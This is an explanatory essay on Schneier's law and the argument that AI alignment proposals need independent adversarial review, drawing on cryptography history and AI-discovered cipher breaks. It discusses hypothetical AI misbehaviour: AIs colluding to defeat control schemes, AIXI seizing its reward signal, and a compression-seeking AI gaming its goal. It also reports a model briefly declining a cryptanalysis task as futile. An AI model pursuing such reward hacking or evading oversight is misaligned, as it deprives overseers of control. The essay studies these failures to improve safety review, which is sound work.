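# Schneier's law as an argument for outside adversarial review of AI safety proposals

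## What Schneier's law says and what a failed attack proves

Schneier's law is a maxim of computer security which holds that anyone can create a security system they can't break themselves, so their failure to break it shows little about how secure it is. It is named after Bruce Schneier, an American cryptographer who gave the idea its best-known wording in a 1998 newsletter piece for amateurs who had invented codes. Some writers on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what their developers or users intend), including Eliezer Yudkowsky, have since applied the maxim to their own field. They argue that a plan for making AI safe deserves little trust until people with no stake in it have tried hard to find its flaws.

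A cipher scrambles a message so that only someone with the key, a short secret, can read it. A simple cipher swaps each letter of the alphabet for another according to a secret table, and it can be defeated by counting letters. E is the most common letter in English, so the most frequent symbol in a long message probably stands for E, and more counting of the same kind soon fills in the rest of the table. Cryptographers call this a break, meaning a demonstrated way to defeat a scheme with less work than its designer claimed it would take. An inventor who hasn't thought of counting letters may well conclude that his messages are safe, because there are about 400 trillion trillion possible tables and nobody could try them all.

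### The memo of 1998

Schneier (1998) published a "Memo to the Amateur Cipher Designer" in his monthly newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*. He was seeing about two new amateur ciphers a week, and he thought the odds of any of them being secure were slim. "Anyone, from the most clueless amateur to the best cryptographer," he wrote, "can create an algorithm that he himself can't break." He thought it was hard to create one that nobody else can break, and that the only way to prove a cipher met this standard was to put it through "years of analysis by the best cryptographers around".

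Those cryptographers are busy. According to the memo, they look at designs by respected colleagues, systems in wide public use such as mobile phones and pay television, and ciphers from the academic literature, but not at designs that unknown people post to internet newsgroups. An amateur's cipher may therefore be unbroken only because no one has tried to break it.

Schneier also passes on a story from a cryptographer friend. An amateur kept bringing this friend a cipher, which the friend would break and the amateur would then patch. Eventually the friend laid three envelopes on a table, each containing a different attack on the latest version. The friend told the amateur to take one, read it, and not come back until he had discovered the other two himself. He never came back. Each of his patches had fixed only the attack he had just seen, and he had no way of finding the next one on his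 own.

The memo's positive example is Twofish, a cipher that Schneier's team had entered in the US government's competition for a new encryption standard. Schneier wrote that anyone could have designed something like it and that its strength lay in the analysis. The team had spent more than 1,000 man-hours attacking Twofish, breaking simplified versions and studying variants. They would have had no confidence in the results without long practice at breaking other people's ciphers. He therefore advised newcomers to first break ciphers that others have already broken, without looking at the answers, then break something new, publish the breaks, and only then start designing.

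Those 1,000 hours came from the builders of Twofish. They were no substitute for the outside attacks that the competition was about to bring, and the memo doesn't present them as one. But Schneier plainly thought they were some evidence of security, which a careless reading of his maxim would rule out.

### Older and later versions

Schneier pointed out in an April 2011 blog post, *Schneier's Law*, that the observation is much older than the memo. He quoted Charles Babbage, the Victorian computing pioneer, who wrote in his 1864 memoir *Passages from the Life of a Philosopher* that every person "even moderately acquainted" with deciphering feels sure he can construct a cipher that nobody else can break. David Kahn wrote in his history *The Codebreakers* that few false ideas had "more firmly gripped the minds of so many intelligent men" than this one.

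The novelist and digital-rights campaigner Cory Doctorow named "Schneier's Law" in *Microsoft Research DRM talk* (2004), where he tried to persuade Microsoft to give up copy protection. He defined it as the rule that anybody can devise a scheme "so clever" that its own inventor sees no way to defeat it. He concluded that the only experimental method for finding the mistakes in a cipher is to describe it to as many smart people as you can and ask them to break it. Otherwise, an enemy may have broken it long ago and be reading your messages.

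By 2006 Schneier was using the maxim to question designers. When someone hands over a system and declares it secure, he wrote, the first thing to ask is "Who the hell are you?", and the next thing to say is "Show me what you've broken". In the 2011 post he also explained how his version differed from the older ones. Babbage and Kahn were describing the inventor's conceit that he can make an unbreakable cipher. Schneier was objecting to people who treat their own failure to break their cipher as evidence that it is unbreakable, which is a bad inference even when the person making it is modest.

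### Three claims under one name

So the name covers a claim about evidence (a designer's failure to break his own scheme is weak support for it), a claim about procedure (outsiders must attack it) and a claim about people (a designer's record of breaking things bears on how far to trust him). These claims are easy to confuse, but they can lead to different judgments of the same cipher. If an unknown publishes a cipher and the best cryptographers fail to break it for twenty years, his lack of a record hardly matters; according to the memo, amateurs do occasionally design strong ciphers. A famous codebreaker's new cipher comes from someone with a strong record, but outsiders may never have attacked it.

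A reader's comment under Schneier's post quotes Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the email encryption program PGP, on an experience that illustrates why the record matters. In college, Zimmermann devised what he thought was a brilliant encryption scheme. Years later he found the same scheme in introductory textbooks, as a homework exercise in elementary codebreaking. He also recalled a senior cryptographer at the US National Security Agency who would never trust an algorithm designed by someone who had not first spent a long time cracking codes.

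In an addition to his 2011 post, Schneier called the law an example of the Dunning-Kruger effect, the finding that people who are bad at something tend to overrate themselves because they lack the skill to see their own errors. In the study he cited, people who scored around the 12th percentile on tests of humour, grammar and logic put themselves, on average, at the 62nd. The effect may well explain the confidence of Babbage's amateurs, but it can't fully explain the law, because Schneier's 1998 sentence also includes "the best cryptographer".

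Schneier's own career has an example. Blaze and Schneier presented MacGuffin, a cipher with an unusual internal structure, at a workshop in December 1994 (*The MacGuffin Block Cipher Algorithm*, 1995). Vincent Rijmen and Bart Preneel broke it at the same workshop. Blaze and Schneier were skilled designers, and they had intended the cipher to provoke analysis of the new structure.

Schneier (2008) gives a better explanation in his *Afterword* to Doctorow's novel *Little Brother*. He says no one is qualified to analyse his own design, because the designer and the analyst are then one person "with the same limits". This argument can be taken further. A competent designer removes every flaw he notices as he works, so any flaws left in the finished scheme are ones he missed, and he is now looking for them with the same knowledge and habits as before. Skill makes such flaws rarer and subtler, but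 it does much less to help him see those that remain.

The same afterword describes the security mindset, the habit of asking how a system can be made to fail as well as how it is meant to work. Schneier's example is someone who can't walk into a shop without working out how to shoplift from it. A builder with this habit will find more of his own mistakes, but Schneier's law still applies to him because, like anyone else, he can't think of every attack.

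In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs stated that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Kerckhoffs's principle limits what a design may depend on keeping secret, whereas Schneier's law concerns who can judge the design. The two are related in practice because outsiders can attack only what they can see, which is why the 1998 memo tells amateurs to publish. But a published cipher may go unread for decades, and a government can have a separate team try to break a cipher it keeps secret.

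### How much a failed attack is worth

The claim about evidence has a simple mathematical form. Let p be the chance that a scheme is sound before anyone attacks it. Let d be the detection chance, the probability that a given reviewer finds a flaw in a scheme that has one. A sound scheme always passes review, since there is nothing to find. A flawed scheme passes with probability 1 − d. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives

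P(sound | no flaw found) = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d))

where the left side means "the probability that the scheme is sound, given that the reviewer found no flaw".

The numbers in this example are invented to show how the formula behaves. Of 1,000 new ciphers, 50 are sound, so p = 5%. Each designer attacks his own cipher and has a 10% chance of detecting a flaw if there is one. The designers catch 95 of the 950 flawed ciphers. The other 855 pass along with the 50 sound ones, so the probability that a passing cipher is sound is 50/905, or about 5.5%. A designer's sincere report that he failed to break his own cipher therefore raises the probability that it is sound by about half a percentage point.

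If an outsider with an 80% chance of detecting a flaw reviews the original 1,000 ciphers, 190 flawed ones get through, and the probability that a cipher that passes is sound rises to 50/240, about 21%. A cipher that has passed this expert review is still about four times as likely to be flawed as sound. If three such outsiders review the ciphers and their failures are independent, fewer than eight flawed ciphers get past all three (950 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 7.6), and the probability rises to about 87%.

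That result depends almost entirely on the three reviewers being independent. If they trained in the same place, know the same attacks and share every blind spot, whatever gets past one gets past all of them. The second and third reviews then add nothing, so 190 flawed ciphers survive and the probability stays at 21%. If nobody looks, d is zero and the probability remains at 5% however many years go by. The amateur with his newsgroup post is in this position.

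The formula can also account for a designer's record. Schneier's memo says that when one of the world's best cryptographers makes a cipher he can't break, it is "worth looking at". His designs start with a higher p, and his attacks on them have a higher d. If p is 50% and d is 40% (again, invented numbers), his failed attack raises the probability to about 63%. That is enough to justify other people's time examining the cipher, but few people would rely on it to protect a bank.

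### The client's cipher

Schneier (1999), in *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis*, described a client who insisted on designing his own encryption algorithm, though he had no training and had never analysed anyone else's. Schneier's firm, Counterpane, broke the algorithm in a day. The client repaired it, and Counterpane broke the second version in two days and later broke a third. Counterpane could not break the fourth version in the 40 hours that the contract specified, and the client went away happy.

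Schneier thought the designer was in one way worse off than before. Any competent cryptographer would have seen that the designer's first algorithm was bad. The fourth came with a written analysis recording that professionals had failed to break it, and another expert who spent a few days on it would probably fail too.

The detection chance in the formula had fallen by the fourth version. Each repair removed a flaw that Counterpane could find within a few days, so any flaw that remained would probably take longer to find. If 40 hours of review would expose only 20% of flawed fourth versions (an invented figure), then passing raises the chance of soundness from 5% to about 6%. The repairs may also have raised p by improving the algorithm, but three failures in a row from an untrained designer give little reason to think so.

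Schneier said that most good cryptographic systems became good through repeated breaking and fixing. He gave the example of IPSec, an internet security protocol that a committee developed in public while many people proposed, broke and modified its parts. The client had bought only a small, fixed amount of this work. Schneier wrote that a standard security review "can only prove insecurity; it can never prove security". The memo five months earlier was less strict, describing years of analysis as a way to prove strength. The formula supports the stricter wording, because the probability that a system is secure rises with each good reviewer who fails to break it, but reaches 100% only if some reviewer is certain to catch every flaw.

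### HAWK

A much harder test of what survival means came in 2026 with HAWK, a digital signature scheme that experts had both designed and reviewed. Digital signatures let a computer prove that a message or a website is genuine. HAWK's designers meant it to withstand future quantum computers and entered it in a selection process that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened in 2022. NIST wanted people to attack the entries. Liu (2025), in *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*, encouraged readers of a public forum to try to break them and to look for errors in their security proofs. HAWK advanced to the third round on May 14, 2026 (NIST, *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*, 2026).

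The following month, its designers were sent an attack on it. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published on July 28, HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one of the company's researchers, took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing to find, develop and verify the attack. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, and mostly gave the model advice on managing the project.

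HAWK relies on lattices, regular grids of points in very many dimensions. Its designers disguised a highly structured lattice, and an attacker has to recognise the original shape under the disguise. Earlier researchers had proved that an attack would be possible if someone could efficiently find a certain kind of hidden symmetry, but they had left open whether HAWK's lattice had one that could be found efficiently. Mythos found one, using several copies of the model working in parallel. The first copy to consider the key idea rejected it as infeasible, and a second copy made it work.

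For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected number of steps needed to recover the secret key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack. Doubling the size of the keys would restore the intended security, but it would also make HAWK too inefficient to compete, and efficiency was the reason for using it. NIST now lists the scheme as withdrawn by its team.

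Two years of review had been evidence in HAWK's favour, but NIST had not treated it as proof. In the forum thread *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026), John Preuß Mattsson quoted the agency's view that a primary challenge for HAWK would be to better understand its "relatively novel security assumptions". Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, said in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that three or four earlier attacks by other researchers "came very close". Daan van Gent, who had worked on one line of attack, thought in retrospect that only one modest step had been missing. A record of "no break found" leaves out these details, so someone who had read the failed attacks would have had better grounds for worry than someone who had only counted them.

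We also can't tell from the two years that passed how much attacking went on. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, points out that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics and extended well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before. The post partly blames the small number of people who have ever worked on problems of this kind, which it considers too few for anyone to be sure that no good attacks remain. On this account, the reviewers could have found the flaw but hadn't got to it yet. Leiden University reports that a human reached similar results later the same week, which fits this account, although the search is easier once someone knows there is something to find.

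Surviving review is still some evidence that a design is secure, despite the HAWK result. Anthropic had the same model attack AES, the standard chosen in the competition that Twofish had entered. AES has been in use since 2001 and, by Anthropic's account, has received more scrutiny than almost any other encryption algorithm. The model at first refused the task, responding that nothing easy was left to find. After several days of further prompting, it improved the best known attack on a weakened form of AES, with 7 rounds of scrambling instead of the full 10, by a factor of between 200 and 800. Even the improved attack needs far more resources than anyone has, and it does not work against the full cipher.

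## How alignment writers argue from the law to outside review

An alignment proposal is a design, training method or plan for aligning an AI system. Some alignment writers think that the author of such a proposal is in much the same position as the inventor of a cipher. Put in order, their argument runs:

1. A designer's failure to find a flaw in his own scheme is weak evidence that it has none.
2. An alignment proposal resembles a cipher, because it must hold against everything that a powerful search might find.
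3. People with no stake in a scheme find flaws that its author misses.
4. Relying on a flawed scheme could do harm that nobody can undo.

Therefore, authors should submit their alignment proposals to outside experts before anyone relies on them.

Premise 1, Schneier's law, is not enough to establish the conclusion. The law would still hold if outsiders were no better than designers at finding flaws, and outside review would then be a waste of time. Premise 3 rules out that possibility.

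Premise 4 matters more to the argument than it may seem to. In the earlier formula, a review exposes a flaw with probability (1 − p)d, the chance that the scheme is flawed times the detection chance. Suppose that 90% of proposals are sound and a reviewer catches only 20% of flaws. Then one review in fifty exposes a flaw. That rate would hardly justify reviewing a spam filter, but it makes review well worth the effort if the flaw could kill a great many people. So someone who thinks most alignment proposals are sound can still accept the conclusion. Premise 2 mostly affects how much review is enough. If proposals really are like ciphers, most of them are flawed, and a few weeks of review that turn up no flaws shouldn't reassure anyone.

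### Yudkowsky's version

The fullest statement of the argument is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AI safety mindset*, a reference page last updated in August 2017. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked on how to align AI more capable than people. He begins by comparing AI safety to computer security. He grants that the comparison is imperfect, since "if everything goes right the AI should not be an adversary", but he thinks a designer who wants things to go right has to ask the questions a codebreaker would ask.

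He illustrates the wrong way to do this with a programmer who invents a cipher called Fast XOR. XOR compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The programmer picks a password, repeats it until it is as long as the message, and XORs the two together. The output looks random, but if the password is six characters long, the same password character encrypts every sixth character of the message. An attacker can therefore split the message into six groups and break each one by counting letters.

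According to Yudkowsky, the programmer has failed to take the attacker's point of view. The programmer pictures someone looking at a lot of random-seeming bits and giving up, rather than someone who badly wants to read the message and won't stop. Yudkowsky sees the same mistake in plans to control AIs by setting them against each other. He writes that, unless prompted, the people who propose these plans don't work through how the AIs might cooperate to defeat the scheme. They "just imagine the AIs giving up".

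Yudkowsky then quotes the 1998 memo and adds a second reason for the law. Schneier's explanation was that a designer has the same limits when checking his work as when designing it. Yudkowsky thinks the designer may also be reluctant to find the flaw. Even someone who has told himself to look hard may "subtly flinch away" from the thoughts that would lead to a break.

An author may miss flaws in a scheme because of reluctance to find them or because of blind spots, and the two explanations call for different reviewers. A close colleague may have no attachment to the scheme, and so no reluctance to find its flaws, but may well share the author's blind spots. A more distant expert with a rival theory is more likely to notice something new, though that expert may want the scheme to fail. Yudkowsky asks for outside experts who "may be more dispassionate", so he seems to be thinking mainly of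 reluctance.

### Schmidhuber's compression goal

His main example is an idea that Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist known for his work on neural networks, proposed at a Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. Schmidhuber thought that an AI whose goal was to compress its sensory data better would be motivated to do science and create art.

Compressing data means describing it in fewer bits, usually by finding a pattern. An astronomer can replace most of a long table of planetary positions with the laws of motion and a few starting values. A machine whose goal was better compression would therefore seem to have a reason to study astronomy, and Yudkowsky agrees that science or art might help it more than doing nothing.

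But an AI that pursued this goal would look for whatever improved compression the most. Yudkowsky argues that it would set up agents to encrypt endless streams of zeros or ones and then reveal the key. Suppose one of them encrypts a million zeros with a 256-bit key. Without the key, the output looks random, so the AI can't store it in much less than a million bits. Once it has the key, it can replace the whole stream with the key and a short instruction to encrypt a million zeros with it. This saves nearly a million bits, and the AI can do the same with a new key a moment later. Plain zeros wouldn't work, because the AI could compress them from the start and would have nothing to improve. No astronomer's discoveries could improve compression this quickly, and the AI would learn nothing about the world from the encrypted streams.

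Yudkowsky suggests that Schmidhuber may have been reluctant to look for anything that scored higher than the activities he valued. This is a guess, and Schmidhuber may not have thought of encryption. Whatever the reason he missed the flaw, anyone can confirm it by checking that encrypted zeros score higher than art under the goal as Yudkowsky states it. The example is weaker evidence for premise 3, since it is a single case and Yudkowsky chose it because there was a flaw to report.

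It does explain premise 2 well. Anyone who predicts that a goal will lead an AI to do science is implicitly claiming that every other possible action scores lower. Schmidhuber compared science and art with doing nothing, but he needed to show that they score higher than every alternative, including ones no human would think of pursuing.

Yudkowsky thinks there are reasons not to share every discovery about how to build advanced AI, but he says that safety schemes in particular should go to outside experts.

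### Bridges and ciphers

Yudkowsky puts the same point in terms of logic by contrasting ciphers with bridges. An engineer needs to find one design that stands up:

∃x Stands(x)

which reads "there is a design x that stands". A cryptographer has to find a design that no attack defeats:

∃x ∀y Fails(y, x)

which reads "there is a design x such that every attack y on it fails". The extra "every" makes the problem harder to solve and also makes it harder to know when you have solved it. The engineer can point to the bridge. The cryptographer can only point to the attacks that have failed so far, which, as Yudkowsky notes, gives a probabilistic argument and no proof about the rest.

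He offers this as a metaphor, and a bridge does have to survive every storm it meets, but a storm doesn't search for the bridge's weakest point. MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue by Yudkowsky, has a numerical example of the difference. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input has about 10^2,400 possible inputs. Suppose that 10^100 of them make it misbehave. Only one input in 10^2,300 is then bad, so a program that receives a billion random inputs a second won't receive a bad one before the end of the universe. An intelligent attacker who understands the program may find one anyway. Coral, the security professional in the dialogue, adds that the search matters, not the hostility. The AI that encrypts zeros fits this description because it searches without any hostility toward Schmidhuber.

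Yudkowsky uses the contrast between bridges and ciphers to argue for a presumption of failure. Most good-faith bridge designs by competent engineers are pretty good, but most new ciphers are not secure, so a cryptographer should assume that his next idea is flawed until it has survived a sustained attack. Yudkowsky also presumes failure for AI because most previous attempts at AI safety have not been complete solutions. In the formula, this is an argument for a low p. Its strength depends on how closely the next proposal resembles past ones, and it doesn't establish how low p should be.

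Premise 4 appears in his comparison with space probes. A company that makes word processors can wait for customers to complain about a bug. NASA, he writes, can't wait for things to break before fixing them, so it repairs even faults that would show up only if the planets lined up in a row. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states the premise more recently. Developers must align a superintelligence before it is powerful enough to kill them, so they can't thoroughly test their methods under the conditions that matter.

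This premise doesn't apply to every alignment proposal. A developer who trains a chatbot to be more polite can release it, watch what happens and repair it. The argument is much stronger for methods that people would rely on to control AI systems capable of causing a catastrophe, which are the cases Yudkowsky has in mind. For these, he goes further than calling for outside review. He writes that a security professional asked to build an operating system that must stay secure for a century, with the world at stake, should answer, "Please don't have the fate of the world depend on that." His first line of defence is an AI that does not want to do harm, so that nobody has to outwit it.

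### Judging people by what they have broken

Yudkowsky also takes up Schneier's demand that designers show what they have broken. He writes that you should ask anyone who claims to be an expert in AI safety about their record of pinpointing structural flaws in proposed solutions. The best evidence is a flaw that the person can demonstrate decisively, not one that remains open to argument. A companion page, *Show me what you've broken*, advises newcomers to expose such flaws in existing proposals before trying to solve whole problems themselves.

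Yudkowsky's model case is AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI acts to maximise a reward signal, and Hutter imagined that its creators would control the signal and use it to train AIXI. Nick Hay, one of Hutter's students, pointed out that AIXI could get more reward by seizing the signal from its creators. Because AIXI is fully formally specified, Yudkowsky says, everyone could agree that it would do this. Someone with a vaguer proposal could have replied that he hadn't meant that. Formal precision therefore makes a proposal easier for outsiders to break, much as publication does for a cipher.

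MIRI had an exercise to teach this way of thinking. It asked each new researcher to write a simple program for a hypercomputer, an imaginary machine with far more computing power than any real one. The program had to do something useful that was too hard for ordinary software. Researchers who couldn't think of one wrote a program that would destroy the world instead. The senior researchers then argued about what the program would really do. The first lesson, according to Yudkowsky, was that simple structures often don't do what you think they do. The exercise trained people to find flaws, but it wasn't outside review, because everyone present worked at MIRI.

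Yudkowsky warns researchers not to "wait around for outside scrutiny" to break their ideas. He thinks someone who never learns to break their own ideas will never come up with a good one. This is consistent with Schneier's law, which concerns only what a designer may conclude when his own attack fails. If the attack succeeds, he has found a real flaw. Schneier's friend with the three envelopes also wanted the amateur to learn to break his own ideas. Self-criticism also saves outside experts' time, which is scarce.

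In a discussion under Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, the page's author explained how a designer's own checking fits with outside review. After a designer fixes the differences he has noticed between the goal he wanted and the goal his system has, he still doesn't know what differences remain. The page's author recommended that the designer write down why he thinks the remaining differences are small and show this reasoning to people who can try to find flaws in it.

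### Who else uses the law

*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2017) cites Schneier's law by name and concludes that only time and careful review by many independent experts can guarantee good security in the long run.

Other writers reach the same conclusion without citing the law, as Yudkowsky himself does in his two "Security Mindset" dialogues of 2017. The first quotes Schneier at length, but on how security professionals think. The character Coral says that any competent person asks the most skilled people available to look for flaws in an idea, because "other minds may come in at a different angle". She also thinks that some inventors can't take an attacker's view even on request. When asked what could go wrong with an encryption scheme called Fast XOR, such an inventor may answer that the encryption is so strong that a user who loses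 the password will never get his data back.

The dialogues are less hopeful about review than *AI safety mindset*. Coral considers asking for scrutiny part of "ordinary paranoia", the easier half of the security mindset. The harder half is designing a system that depends on fewer assumptions. For example, an ordinary paranoid carefully hides the file of users' passwords, while a better designer stores only a scrambled form of each password that nobody can feasibly reverse, so a thief who reads the file still can't use it to log in. In MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Coral says that a company building something new and critical needs experienced security professionals with high authority, including a co-founder. She says one adviser isn't enough, because a leader who doesn't understand the problem will bargain with an outsider's advice until little of it is left.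 If Coral is right, outside review can expose a bad scheme, but developers can't rely on it to produce a good one.

*Security Mindset* (elspood, 2022) draws similar lessons from experience, though it names neither Schneier nor the maxim. elspood, a pseudonymous security professional, had attacked and defended computer systems for a living since 2000. For every feature a team planned, elspood used to ask for three "abuser stories" about how someone might misuse it, such as a customer who pays minus $100 in the hope of a refund. Most engineers found this way of thinking hard to learn, but one or two "champions" in a team greatly improved its chances.

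One of elspood's clients made the same mistake as the amateur who patched his cipher after each break. Every year elspood attacked the client's website and reported the same weakness, and every year the client added a filter for the latest attack without fixing the cause. Even so, elspood thinks long lists of known attacks are worth making, because the software industry needed many examples of this weakness before it understood the proper fix. Alignment researchers may have to imagine most of their examples, since the first real one could be fatal.

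The post comes closest to outside review when it proposes bounties. Software companies pay outsiders who report flaws, and elspood wants to extend the practice to AI, mostly to reward people who reveal dangerous projects or share their safety plans. If a very large bounty goes unclaimed, that is some evidence that there is nothing to find, and better evidence than silence without a bounty, because the money gives people a reason to look. As a practitioner, elspood guesses that probably no more than a few non-trivial programs could go a year under a million-dollar bounty without a payout. If that is roughly right, software still mostly fails the test that premise 2 would set for alignment proposals, despite decades of work on securing it.

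More recent writers have reached the same conclusion through other arguments. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) draws on aviation, nuclear regulation and Karl Popper's philosophy of science to argue that a safety claim should need more evidence the more severe and irreversible the harm would be if it were wrong. Navaie concludes that researchers should commission at least one "independent, hostile replication" of any major safety claim. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attack on its central claim. The sample is tiny, one person coded it, and the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%. A paper also can't cite a replication that comes after it, so the result mainly shows that outside checking rarely happens before publication, which is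 when Navaie wants it.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) concerns a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The paper recommends external review to counter developers' confirmation bias and conflicted incentives, which is the same argument as premise 3 but without the reference to cryptography.

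Wei Dai's argument is closer to Schneier's. In *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics* (2025), Dai recalls interning in a software company's cryptography department when someone in another department had invented a pseudorandom number generator and insisted on using it in a product. Dai had no experience with this kind of codebreaking but quickly found a clean attack, and the inventor gave up. So a reviewer need not be a top cryptographer to find what a confident author has missed.

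Dai wants alignment researchers to be just as cautious about metaethics, the study of what moral values are. An AI built to discover objective moral truths, for example, could be disastrous if there are none. He objects only to building highly consequential systems on new ideas without extensive review and a consensus that the ideas are likely to be right. But he is pessimistic about persuading people, because a critic can rarely break a philosophical idea as conclusively as Dai broke the generator. The critic can show that the idea has a strange implication, but its author can accept the implication and keep the idea.

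## Where the comparison with cryptography holds and where it fails

One reason to doubt premise 2, that an alignment proposal resembles a cipher, is Dai's point that critics can rarely break a philosophical idea. Another is that ciphers are unusual even within cryptography.

A commenter under *Show me what you've broken* objected that "we couldn't break it" is generally the best result you can hope for with ciphers, but that in the rest of cryptography and in alignment "we can say much more". Someone replied that breaking a well-studied system brings prestige and is how people in computer security show competence. This reply defends Schneier's claim about people, but the commenter was questioning his claim about evidence. In a 2007 comment on *Mathematicians vs. Cryptographers*, a reader of Schneier's blog similarly wrote that much of public-key cryptography comes with proofs, while fast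 ciphers generally don't.

### Proofs and what they rest on

Most of these proofs are security reductions, which show that breaking a scheme would require solving a mathematical problem assumed to be hard. Michael Rabin's 1979 encryption system has a simple reduction. The owner picks two large secret primes and publishes their product, n. A sender encrypts a number by squaring it, dividing by n and transmitting only the remainder.

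Suppose someone builds a machine that can undo this for n = 77. You choose 10, square it to get 100, and give the machine the remainder, 23. The squares of 10, 32, 45 and 67 all leave a remainder of 23, so the machine has no way to determine which one you chose. If it returns 45, you subtract 10 to get 35, and the largest number that divides both 35 and 77 is 7, one of the secret primes. If it returns 32, the same steps give the other prime, 11. Getting back 10 or 67 doesn't help, but about half of all attempts succeed. So anyone who can decrypt these messages can also factor n, and if factoring is too hard for an attacker, so is decryption.

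Someone reviewing Rabin's system can therefore check the proof and then ask whether factoring is hard, instead of trying to imagine every possible way of decrypting a message. This saves a great deal of expert time. The lecture slides *modeling the security of cryptography part 1 secret key* ask whether codebreakers have "actually studied" AES-CBC-MAC, which authenticates a message by applying AES repeatedly. For messages of a fixed length they hardly need to, because cryptographers have proved that an attack on AES-CBC-MAC would give an attack on AES, which many people have studied.

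Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes caused a dispute in 2006 by arguing that this theorem-and-proof style is often of limited relevance to cryptography. In an angry reply, *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006), the theorist Oded Goldreich argued that attackers usually do something the designer did not expect, so the designer's intuition is a poor guide, and "the intuition that really counts is the one of the adversary". He accepted that reductions rest on assumptions but thought simple assumptions were easier to judge than complicated systems. His example is the zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. He thought uninformed intuition would suggest such proofs can't exist for hard problems. Cryptographers believe they do exist because they follow from a much simpler assumption, that some processes are easy to do and hard to reverse.

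According to *Some background on the possibility of an impending cryptographic disaster* (benwr, 2026), the main reason to believe the simple assumption is that nobody has yet found an easy way to solve the problems in question. Basically no problem has been proved to be hard in the way cryptography needs. So a reduction still depends on people having failed to break something, though now many people have failed to solve an old and simple problem.

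### The lattice results of November 2026

Even assumptions of this kind can come under attack. Several new encryption standards depend on a problem called learning with errors, in which an attacker has to solve a large system of equations that contains small random errors. The standards use versions based on structured lattices (grids of points with extra algebraic structure, which HAWK also used) because they make the schemes faster.

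A 2012 paper by Vadim Lyubashevsky, Chris Peikert and Oded Regev offered "very strong hardness guarantees" for one structured version, provided that certain problems on ideal lattices are hard. In June 2026, the cr.yp.to blog argued that researchers had since attacked ideal lattices so successfully that no expert would now advocate relying on them as a foundation. If that is right, the proof is still valid but no longer gives much assurance. The structured problem may still be hard, but people would need another reason to believe it.

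In November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that attacks some of these structured problems by exploiting their structure. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that most practical attacks ignore this structure and so treat structured lattices as if they were as hard as generic ones. For a fixed number of structured components, each of size n, the new algorithm's running time grows roughly as n^(log n), which is far slower than exponential growth. Leaving out constants, doubling n from 1,024 to 2,048 raises a running time of n^(log₂ n) from 2^100 to 2^121 steps, while a running time of 2^n rises from 2^1,024 to 2^2,048 steps.

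The constants matter a great deal here. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group, even 2^1,000 quantum operations would be far too few for the new algorithm to attack the smallest versions of the current US standards. Older attacks need far fewer operations and are still far out of reach. The standards also gain strength by adding components while keeping n at 256, so the new algorithm's advantage at large n doesn't carry over directly. But the panel thought it reasonable to expect improvements soon, and it didn't know whether they would reduce the computation needed to break the standards. It advised continuing to move to these standards, choosing the highest security level an application can support, and developing alternatives based on different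 mathematics.

A month earlier, an OpenAI model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about the minimum time needed to solve certain logic problems. Theorists had used it as a premise in many proofs that other problems are hard. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the new algorithm improves on trying every possibility only on inputs with at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, which no computer could store. So an assumption can fail without making any practical system less secure, at least at first.

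The commenter was right that cryptographers can say more than "we couldn't break it". Reductions identify the problem to attack, and attacks can also increase confidence. Anthropic's work also strengthened the theoretical case for unstructured lattices, which the panel counted as meaningful evidence for their security. But outsiders still have to attack the assumption. The commenter didn't say what the equivalent of a reduction would be for alignment. It would need a precise definition of safe behaviour and a simple assumption that implies it. A proposal without these is still in roughly the same position as a new cipher.

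### Whether there is an adversary

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the risk of catastrophe from AI at about 5%, disputed premise 2 on different grounds in 2023. He argued that most fields are unlike computer security and that machine learning is itself unusual, so intuitions from other fields shouldn't be trusted there. For example, a rocket with randomly enlarged fuel tanks will explode, while a larger neural network usually works better. He also thought the security mindset would be a terrible way to raise children with good values.

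Pope's main argument is that nothing is trying to defeat the person who trains an AI. A security measure that blocks 99% of new attacks soon blocks almost none, because attackers adapt to it. Pope thought that a training method that produced an AI with acceptable values 99% of the time would be very close to a full solution, because the training process wouldn't adapt to make it fail more often. People do try to trick chatbots into misbehaving, but in his view the chatbots aren't trying to trick themselves.

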